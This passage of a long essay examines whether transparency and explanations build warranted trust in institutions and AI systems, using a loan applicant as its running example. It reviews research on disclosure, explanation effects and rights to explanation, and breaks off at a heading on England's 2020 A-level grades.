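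Research on corruption supports a modest version of the reply. Open Government Partnership's *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018) reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 56 studies, which found that transparency reduced government corruption by a small but statistically significant amount. Disclosing budgets and putting information online had substantially larger effects than freedom-of-information laws. The journal version, Chen and Ganapati's *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?* (2023), adds that the effect was greater on subjective measures of corruption than on objective ones, so some of the benefit may be a change in how corrupt a government seems.

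Deterrence makes institutions more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily help people judge which ones to trust. Fear of a regulator might make Ana's lender more careful with its records. If the regulator kept its findings confidential, Ana would have no new reason to trust the lender, even though it deserved more trust than before.

### Evidence on trust in government

Since 2002, researchers have tested whether transparency raises citizens' trust in government. Wang and Guan (2023), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, pooled 436 results from 49 studies and found a positive and statistically significant average effect of 0.13. Read as a correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, this would mean that transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The effect was weaker when governments disclosed information through computers and when they disclosed how they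 made decisions. Online disclosure thus seems to do relatively well at reducing corruption but relatively badly at raising trust, as we would expect if deterring misconduct and giving people reasons to trust are separate tasks.

Wang and Guan's average may also be too high. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found that 20 had taken their measures of transparency and trust from the same source, typically a single survey. This can create a spurious correlation, because a cheerful person may rate the government as both more open and more trustworthy. Only one of the 20 had guarded against this problem. Ripamonti set aside the other 19, of which 90% had reported a positive effect and none a negative one. Of the 27 that remained, 10 found that transparency increased trust, 6 that it reduced trust and 3 that it made no difference, while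 8 had mixed results. This count ignores the size of each effect, so it can't replace Wang and Guan's average, but it is a reason to doubt that average if their 49 studies include similar surveys.

The experiments that Ripamonti describes suggest that the type of information matters a great deal.

| What people saw | Country | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of a local council's debates | Netherlands | Fell |
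| How officials set priorities in health care | Sweden | Fell |
| How the courts work | Netherlands | Rose |
| Their own Social Security statements | United States | Rose |
| Detailed results of the government's handling of the pandemic | Ireland | Rose among people who already trusted the government, fell among those who did not |

The Social Security statements are closest to what O'Neill recommends, and to a letter about Ana's own score. They gave people understandable information about their own pensions, and recipients knew more about the system and were more confident that it would pay them when they retired. The Irish result gives less reason to hope that facts will persuade sceptics.

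Some researchers thought people might value the right to see information more than the information itself. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested this by telling American adults about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. According to Ripamonti, trust fell slightly in one of the two experiments and did not change significantly in the other.

Most of this research measures whether trust goes up, while O'Neill wants to know whether people trust the right institutions. In another Dutch experiment, people read about environmental results in a very positive, a positive or a slightly balanced version. Those who read the slightly balanced version trusted the government less, so an agency that cared only about raising trust would have a reason to choose spin. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how any version compares with saying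 nothing. In Argentina, people who read that their local government had missed its targets trusted it less than people who read that it had met them. That is how people should respond if they place their trust well, though a reformer hoping for more trust might count it as a failure of transparency.

O'Neill's preference for independent judges has some support. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about how well public bodies perform improved people's attitudes, and that its effects tended to be stronger when it came from third parties. These stronger effects don't establish that the third parties were right.

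### Experts who must justify themselves to everyone

O'Neill worried that publicity would change what people say. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that it can also change what they do, and for the worse. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, considers cases where the public, or politicians acting for it, assess the work of experts. The argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to people who are not experts.
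2. Many of the experts' real reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Some expert reasoning, such as a climate model, is fully written down, but only another expert can judge it. Other expertise can't be fully written down. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movements and eye contact that the baby is ill, without being able to state a rule.

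Nguyen distinguishes three responses to the pressure. Experts may invent public reasons that differ from their real ones, which is the deception O'Neill described. If outsiders can check those reasons, experts may limit themselves to actions they can defend in public. Or they may let the public reasons guide their choices and aim directly at whatever outsiders measure. Members of the US Congress once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts because plays it had funded sold few tickets. Judging whether a play is groundbreaking takes expertise, but anyone can read box-office figures. An arts funder could respond by choosing the best plays among those with decent sales, or it could start choosing plays because they sell well.

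Charities faced similar pressure. For much of its existence, the watchdog Charity Navigator rated them mainly on how little they spent on administration. This looked sensible to donors, but charities cut staff and facilities in response, until some could no longer work effectively. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could appear to be failing because it convicted fewer traffickers.

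Nguyen says O'Neill considered only deception. This is true of her remarks about transparency, but elsewhere in the same lectures she describes schools and hospitals that change what they do to improve their figures. O'Neill blames targets and central control for this, while Nguyen blames the demand that outsiders be able to judge. Several of Nguyen's examples involve both causes, so they don't show how much harm disclosure would do when no ranking or budget depends on it.

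A loan officer might notice that Ana's one late payment fell in the month she moved house, and approve her because a lost letter seems to explain it. If the officer had to defend every approval to the public, following the points would be safer. But the same discretion would let a prejudiced officer refuse her and claim to be relying on experience, and Ana couldn't tell whether that was true. Nguyen acknowledges that the parts of a decision nobody has to explain can contain unseen bias and corruption as well as skill and sensitivity. Nguyen therefore thinks we need both trust and transparency, and can hope only for a "painful compromise".

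Close scrutiny is easiest to justify when experts are likely to be corrupt or biased and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned. It does the most damage when skilled and honest experts answer to careless or hostile overseers. For example, the staff of a support programme for gay and transgender people may have to explain their work to a public that dislikes the people they help.

Having experts answer to other experts, as O'Neill's intelligent accountability would, can reduce the damage. In Nguyen's example, one philosophy department rates the work of another's students. This could reassure someone who trusts philosophers in general, but not a legislator who thinks philosophy is worthless. Similarly, having former loan officers examine her lender might not reassure Ana if she distrusts how the whole trade treats people who have just moved.

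## Can policy aim at trust in AI systems?

O'Neill and Nguyen wrote about trust in people and in the institutions people run. Many AI policies aim for the public to trust machines as well. Ana's lender makes promises and can apologise for breaking them, but its formula only multiplies and adds. If it makes no sense to trust a formula, a policy of increasing such trust is confused. Otherwise, we still need to know when more trust would be good.

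### Trust and reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people may reasonably react when each fails. Someone who oversleeps may reasonably be disappointed by a broken alarm clock, but feel let down, or even betrayed, by a friend who forgot a promise to wake them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers now treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what that factor is.

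Baier thought that we trust people when we count on them to act out of goodwill towards us. Critics reply that we often trust strangers without assuming they care about us. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that we trust people when we rely on them to keep a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example, in which you always bring too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on you but has no right to feel betrayed on the day you bring less, unless the two of you have agreed to share lunch.

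Hawley's account suits institutions better. Ana's lender probably feels no goodwill towards her, but it has committed to recording her payments accurately. She can trust it to do that, and she can fairly resent the lender if she loses the loan because a clerk was careless.

Trust also seems to involve not checking. If you lend someone your car and secretly follow them to make sure they drive straight home, you aren't trusting them. A rule that let Ana inspect everything her lender did would therefore replace some of her trust with monitoring. She might well prefer that, but it would be odd to say the rule builds trust.

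### Can anyone trust a machine?

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people cannot trust AI systems. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On the affective account, people count on the goodwill of those they trust, and AI has no feelings. On the normative account, they hold those they trust responsible, and nobody can hold a program responsible for what it does. AI meets only the requirements of the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction that something will perform well, and Ryan thinks this is just reliance. He therefore objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI" in the guidelines of the EU's expert group, and worries that it draws attention away from the companies that should be held responsible for their systems.

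The philosopher Karen Jones had made a similar distinction in 1996, writing that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, among which she included firms and government bodies. On this view, Ana can trust her lender but can only rely on its formula. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell share Ryan's worry about responsibility. They draw on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, in which people are understood through their relationships, and propose treating trust in AI as trust between people who deal with each other through an AI system.

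One reply is that there is more than one kind of trust. Paul Faulkner distinguishes affective trust, which others can betray, from predictive trust, which means relying on something and believing it will deliver. A machine can't betray anyone, but people can have predictive trust in it. *Keep Trusting*, a defence of the idea of trustworthy AI, similarly holds that trust in AI and trust between people share a core but are distinct.

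Ryan could answer that this only relabels reliance. A better reply is that the word "reliance" leaves out whether someone checks the system. Ferrario and Loi (2022) use an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", on which trusting something means relying on it without checking up on it. Two doctors may both rely on a system that reads scans, but one re-examines every scan and the other has stopped doing so. The second doctor has an attitude that the first lacks, and patients have an interest in whether it is justified. The system does not need feelings for the doctor to trust it in this sense.

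This reply shows that trust in AI is a real attitude that policy has reason to care about, but it doesn't answer Ryan's point about responsibility. If the formula deducts 40 points for a payment that Ana made on time, she needs a person or company to complain to, and predictive trust in the formula doesn't give her one.

### Warranted trust

Most research on trust in AI concerns this thinner attitude. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it as believing that a model will keep to some "contract" and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the person counts on the model to do, such as predicting repayment correctly or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The question "Do you trust this model?" therefore has no definite meaning unless the contract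 is stated.

Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Trust in a trustworthy model can therefore still be unwarranted. Suppose loan officers trust a model because its screens look professional. The model may be accurate, perhaps because the company had the money to hire good engineers as well as good designers. But the officers would have trusted it just as much if it had been useless, so their trust is unwarranted even though it does no harm.

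Jacovi and colleagues propose a test based on this definition:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse at keeping its contract.
3. Measure their trust again.

If loan officers rate their trust in an AI system at 7 out of 10, and the rating falls to 4 after several weeks with a version that makes many more mistakes, at least some of their trust was warranted. If the rating stays at 7, something other than accuracy is sustaining their trust. It would be unethical for a lender to run this test on real applicants, so it should be done in a laboratory.

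Under this definition, an explanation could also help without making the model more accurate, by showing users when to follow it. For example, a model might be right about half of all loan applicants, which is no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about employees and usually wrong about the self-employed, a loan officer can follow it only for employees. To find out whether real explanations have this effect, researchers have to look separately at cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

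### Visible models and large mistakes

An early experiment, reported in René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), measured only attitudes. In it, 103 students on an online course graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted each grade to correct for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third read the explanation and saw the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the explanation restored trust, but adding the figures removed the benefit. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups.

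This result shows at most which amount of transparency made disappointed students most trusting. It doesn't show that there is a right amount, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of one. If the original grades gave the students good grounds to doubt the adjustment, those who saw the most information may have made the best judgement.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a simple model works helps people use it well. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its parameters, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or all eight of the facts participants saw about each apartment. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version,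 so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the parameters of the two-input model were best at working out what it would predict, so it was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. Participants would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model.

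The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the $350,000 parameter corrected the price less than people with a black box did. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The parameters probably gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms.

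These results don't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models. The participants were recruited online from the public, and the task was limited to one kind of prediction. The researchers chose the strange apartment because they could see from the parameters that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. An expert with time to study a visible model can predict where it will fail, even if a busy user can't. For Ana's lender, this suggests showing the formula to an auditor and warning loan officers whenever an application is unusual.

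### Explanations and wrong answers

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) has since pooled such experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, enough to move an average unaided person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. Explanations accounted for little of this gain. People who had both predictions and explanations did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had predictions alone, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the most carefully conducted studies, adding explanations improved performance by 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

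Explanations have a clearer association with trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies, mostly of systems older than today's chatbots, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether the people who trusted more had good reason to.

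Language models make the problem harder because they produce fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

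| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on the right and wrong answers. People agreed so often with wrong answers because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

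Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether its answer was right or wrong. They did more good than harm here, but only because half the answers were right and the increase was larger for those. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. The sources were also real and mostly relevant, which isn't always true of what chatbots cite.

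Theta's explanations gave reasons to believe its answers but didn't describe how a model had arrived at them, so they were closer to justifications than to explanations in the sense used for Ana's loan. A visibly bad argument for a wrong answer can still be useful as a warning. Agreement with the wrong answer was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. A developer who made the explanations consistent without correcting the answers would remove this warning.

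Three studies from 2026 had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Written explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o made people follow its predictions more often, whether they were right or wrong, and accuracy stayed about the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them reject wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although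 their confidence had risen.

Professional training may not solve the problem. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that marked parts of the image did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

Explanations might work better if people could learn from their mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that explanations tended to help when participants learned the right answers afterwards. But only ten of the studies gave such feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still did not improve accuracy. A loan officer would have to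 wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and would never learn whether a refused applicant like Ana would have repaid.

### Admitting that AI was used

Many transparency rules require only that people be told when AI is involved. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how such disclosure affects trust. People consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less if the professor disclosed using it for grading. Trust fell further if someone else exposed the use of AI.

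These experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, not in the AI, and they count against the assumption that disclosure leads to trust. The professor who disclosed was more honest than one who kept quiet, and students who think an AI grades badly learned something relevant. But a government that judged a disclosure rule by its effect on trust might conclude that the rule had failed. The finding about exposure gives professors who expect to be caught a reason to be honest. The others have a reason to stay silent, so a voluntary rule would penalise the people who followed it.

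### What trust surveys measure

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least one person in five therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Willingness to trust was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%). The survey took place around the end of 2024, and AI has spread considerably since then.

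A gap like this can arise because relying on a system is different from trusting it. People may use a system they don't trust because their employer expects it, or because they intend to check its output. But about two-thirds of the employees in the survey who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

O'Neill's objection to polls about doctors applies here too, because the questions are about AI in general. Respondents may be thinking of a chatbot, a driverless car or a system that refuses loans, and their concern may be accuracy, privacy or jobs. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the survey doesn't specify the contract. The respondents also risk nothing by answering.

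Even when people are asked about a single system, their stated trust is a poor guide to their behaviour. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in their first experiment that people expressed slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model than in the complicated black box, but followed both equally closely. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched a language model's claims about scholarly papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

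*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far dermatologists followed an AI's advice. Those who trusted the AI more were better at accepting correct advice and worse at resisting wrong advice. Whether more trust would have helped their patients therefore depends on how often the AI was wrong.

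### Acceptable risk and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the EU conflates a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. They reviewed research on trust in public institutions and in AI, and concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and was promising more than regulation could deliver. They were unsure whether the law would increase citizens' trust, and warned that people might trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserved.

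They wrote about the Act while it was still a proposal, but the final text also requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 2,000 out of 100,000 applicants. An expert might find this acceptable because human loan officers make more mistakes. But if most of those 2,000 people had recently moved house, Ana would have good reason not to trust the model with her application. Judging acceptability means weighing harms and benefits for everyone, whereas Ana needs to know what she can rely on the model to do for someone like her.

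The EU could reply that a law needs a threshold. An inspector can check whether a provider has tested a system and dealt with the risks it found, but can't certify how much each citizen ought to trust it. That is a good defence of the requirement, but not of the word "trustworthy", which can lead people to treat a pass as advice about their own case. Amugongo and colleagues add that distrust can be a reasonable response to past discrimination or surveillance, even if a system complies with every rule.

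### When public trust is a legitimate aim

Governments still have good reason to care about public trust. People who distrust a useful system lose its benefits. In the apartment experiments, participants did worse on ordinary apartments without a model, and those who had one lost accuracy when they departed from it. A patient who refuses an accurate scan because a computer will read it may lose much more. Most people also can't test the systems they encounter. They rely on medicines and lifts partly because someone else inspects them, and an AI regulator could offer similar assurance.

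Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend measures of this kind: giving more of the affected groups a say in how organisations use AI, giving people ways to get errors corrected, and regulating so that companies compete for trust. If Ana's lender had to correct a wrong payment record within a week, she would have better grounds for trusting it, whether or not she felt any different. But companies can also compete for trust with advertising or fluent explanations, so regulators would have to make sure that companies were rewarded only for better performance.

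Suppose a government makes lenders send explanatory letters, and a year later the share of applicants who trust their lender has risen from 45% to 60%. This rise alone does not show whether the policy succeeded. If auditors compared payment records with bank statements and found errors in 5% of files in both years, applicants would trust lenders more even though lenders had become no more careful. If errors had fallen to 1%, the additional trust might be justified. If errors had risen to 10%, a fall in trust would have been better.

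To learn whether applicants trust lenders in the right cases, the government would also have to compare how applicants behave when the lender is right and when it is wrong. It could check whether applicants with errors in their files challenge refusals more often than applicants with correct files. If the letters made both groups less likely to complain, a survey would show more trust, but people wrongly refused a loan would be less likely to get one.

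## What does justifying a decision require beyond explaining it?

The formula fully explains why the lender refused Ana, but it doesn't settle whether penalising people who have just moved is acceptable. The lender would have to justify the penalty, and people may disagree about whose standard the justification should meet.

Zerilli says in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified. An explanation can do that when people already have firm views about what it reveals. If Ana learned that the lender had taken off 60 points for her religion, she wouldn't need any further argument to conclude that the decision was unjustified. But few people have such firm views about whether a lender should count how long an applicant has lived at an address.

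### The refusal, the rule and the system

Ana could be objecting to the refusal itself, to the formula, or to the lender's decision to use a formula at all.

| What the lender has to justify | What Ana might ask | Standards that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| This refusal | Did you apply your formula correctly, to true facts about me? | The lender's own formula and accurate records |
| The formula | Why do you take a recent move as a reason to refuse people? | Evidence about repayment, discrimination law, and moral views about judging people by what others did |
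| The use of a scoring system | Why doesn't a loan officer hear my side? | A comparison with the alternatives, by whatever the lender, its regulator or the public cares about most |

A good answer to one question may not help with the others. The lender can apply an indefensible formula without error, and a fair formula can give the wrong result because a clerk entered the wrong date. For the last question, the Alan Turing Institute suggests comparing a system's performance with that of other systems or human decision-makers. Such a comparison might show that the formula predicts repayment better than loan officers do, but Ana could accept that and still think people should have a chance to explain a late payment.

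The standards also differ in who can apply them. The lender can check its own arithmetic, but neither the lender nor Ana can settle alone whether the formula is fair to people who move.

### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints about models that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work out what it will do. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rule but can't think of a sensible reason why it should hold. For example, one company found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A rule favouring such applicants would fit in one line, so it wouldn't be inscrutable, but an applicant who read it wouldn't know whether it measured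 initiative, reflected a coincidence or stood in for something unlawful.

Better explanations can overcome inscrutability, but they reveal a nonintuitive rule without making sense of it. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge a decision once it has been explained, often without noticing. Any doctor would have distrusted the pneumonia model's link between asthma and survival. If the model had linked skin cancer to pneumonia instead, even an expert could not have said why the link might be right or wrong.

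Anyone who relies on intuition therefore needs a default for statistical relationships that seem strange. In the computer science examples that Selbst and Barocas discuss, people keep a relationship unless it is obviously wrong. Some legal scholars would exclude it unless someone can make sense of it. An advisory bulletin from the US Federal Reserve is closer to the second approach for credit, recommending that each factor have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. The number of years an applicant has lived at an address would probably meet that standard, since it is easy to imagine that settled people repay more reliably.

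But a story can be easy to imagine and still be false. While writing about the model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and concluded that either version would have convinced them. Intuition can also lead people to reject a true pattern because it is unfamiliar, and finding such patterns is a main reason to use machine learning.

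They therefore want developers to record the values and constraints they started with, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation uses its outputs. One lender may want as few defaults as possible, another the highest profit, and a third to reach people whom other lenders overlook. One may automatically refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. None of this appears in a model's parameters. A predatory lender could use a sound prediction of default to find people who will accept an excessive interest rate, and we can condemn that without looking at the model.

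A company could publish its record as an impact statement, or keep it private until a lawsuit or audit requires disclosure. Ana's lender might have noted that it considered using rent payments instead of years at an address but found the data too expensive. Critics would know that an alternative existed and could ask whether the saving was worth the harm to people who move for work. The record is still the lender's own account, so outsiders would have to check it. A lender can also take care and still choose a bad rule, and Selbst and Barocas claim only that showing care and thoughtfulness can "sometimes" justify a model.

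### A right to be given reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people are entitled to reasons for decisions. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To be justified, the right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, nothing else must protect that interest equally well, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable.

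People have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things because nobody tells him the charge or the rules.

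Ana needs different explanations for different parts of this interest. To plan, she needs to know the rule and some general facts about cause and effect, such as what tends to help people repay loans. To object to the rule or to how the lender applied it, she needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it.

Vredenburgh considers the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough, but people can have such evidence without recognising it. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in the United States that involved personality tests. Every employer turned him down, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Most applicants, without a lawyer in the family, could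 have the same evidence and never realise there was anything to challenge, because they wouldn't know what the test was supposed to show or why the employer thought it relevant.

A more serious difficulty is that a simple explanation may be inaccurate, a detailed one may be incomprehensible, and tailoring one to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules, and give people free access to experts who can help them use it. In Australia, for example, the government looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. People with seasonal work seemed to have earned money in weeks when they had earned nothing, and received false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could get their debts corrected without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

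A lender could satisfy this right with a poor reason. Vredenburgh deliberately asks for less than a full public justification, which would have to offer reasons that every citizen should find reasonable. The lender could probably satisfy the right by telling Ana that, in its records, people who moved recently repay less often. Ana could reply that she moved for a better job, or ask to see the figures, but the right would not guarantee that anyone agreed with her. Vredenburgh adds that an explanation can't get a decision overturned without an appeals process.

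Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. One reason to doubt the right is that Ana mainly wants a fair decision. If an inspector reliably found and corrected every wrong refusal, Ana would lose little by never hearing the reasons. Real inspectors miss errors, though, and the people affected often know facts that nobody else does. Vredenburgh partly agrees, accepting that explanations aren't always the best remedy. If a law made banks use a variety of scoring models, for example, a personal explanation from any one bank would matter less.

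### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, address the public, or a regulator acting for it, instead of the individual applicant. They want organisations to publish what an impartial person would need in order to judge a system, and they divide this into four parts. Ana's lender might publish the following:

| Part | What the lender might publish |
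|---|---|
| Value transparency: the goals, and why they are worth pursuing | It wants to profit from loans that people repay, without treating women worse than men |
| Translation transparency: how it turned the goals into something measurable | "Repaid" means no payment more than 90 days late, and "not worse" means wrongly refusing the same share of men and women |
| Performance transparency: how far the system achieves the goals, and how anyone knows | Error rates for each group, and the past loans it used for testing |
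| Consistency transparency: proof that it applies the same rule to everyone | Evidence such as a cryptographic proof, and a notice whenever the formula changes |

Debatable choices are easiest to miss in the second part. Loi and colleagues imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep terrorists out. If its designers simply maximise the share of correct identifications, they treat letting a terrorist in as no worse than turning a fan away. Security experts would object to this choice as soon as they read about it, and the purpose of publishing it is to draw such objections.

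Explanations of single decisions don't contain this information, and they can even mislead. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that someone of another race would have got the loan. This sounds like discrimination, but the lender may have included race to make the model's errors more equal between groups. Only the pattern across many applicants shows whether the lender is discriminating or correcting for unequal errors.

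Loi and colleagues also claim that a decision that turns out to be wrong can still be justified if the system that made it is justified. They adapt an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged individual shares of wealth by whether just institutions had produced them. If a lender's goals are justifiable, it achieves them to a justifiable degree, and it treats everyone alike, then all its decisions would be justified, including a refusal of someone who would have repaid, since no lender can predict perfectly. If Ana asks for an exception, the lender can answer that granting one only to her would be unfair, and that granting one to everyone who asked would defeat the purpose of the system.

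This argument is persuasive for errors of prediction, but not for errors of fact. If Ana paid on time and a clerk recorded the payment as late, the lender never applied its rule to her real circumstances. The argument also depends on what counts as a justifiable degree of success. A formula that wrongly refuses 2% of applicants may seem less acceptable if it refuses the same people repeatedly. If every lender in the country copied the formula, Ana could be turned away everywhere, and each refusal would be justified on this account.

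### Dependence on whoever explains

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk is concerned with governments and how explanations affect the balance of power between officials, experts and citizens. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual explanation gives people more power to get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them, because they have to take the advice on authority and can't examine the reasons behind it.

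Some American counties use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents what they would have to do to keep their child, which might include moving house or getting treatment for a mental illness. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them and they could not ask anyone about it. By obeying, they would also make the system's predictions more accurate, which would make the system harder to reform. Ana's case is milder, but she might turn down a job in another city because her lender told her to stay where she was for two more years.

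Publishing technical details makes the public dependent in a different way, on the experts who can interpret them. These experts often work for the companies that build the systems, and they decide what to simplify and what to leave out. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about its child-welfare tool. It released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool treats families unfairly by race or income, and Pamuk complains that county officials have never defended its trade-offs in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

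Pamuk lists five things that a government could justify:

1. the decision in one person's case
2. the algorithm's rule
3. the choice of what the system should maximise
4. how developers trained it to do this, and how well it succeeds
5. its effects on society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and technical transparency deal with the first two. Pamuk's proposal, system-level justification, concentrates on the other three. Officials would have to defend them in terms the public can understand, and the public could respond through hearings, elections or protest. Under the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Students would learn from a counterfactual which phrases to avoid. To give a system-level justification, officials would have to say how they defined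 support for terrorism and how many wrongly cancelled visas they would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

Pamuk wants much of the same information as Loi and colleagues but disagrees with them about the standard for judging an algorithm. Loi and colleagues appeal to an impartial point of view. Pamuk thinks that an algorithm which creates new winners and losers is like a new budget, so citizens should judge it by political standards, which may be partisan. The danger is that a majority could approve a system that harms an unpopular minority. Pamuk would still have courts protect individual rights, but many unfair rules violate nobody's legal rights.

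Pamuk's proposal also needs experts, because somebody has to check the data when officials claim that a system has reduced unfairness. Vredenburgh's free experts would at least work for the people affected. Pamuk's proposal fits a private lender less well, because Ana can't vote out its managers.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

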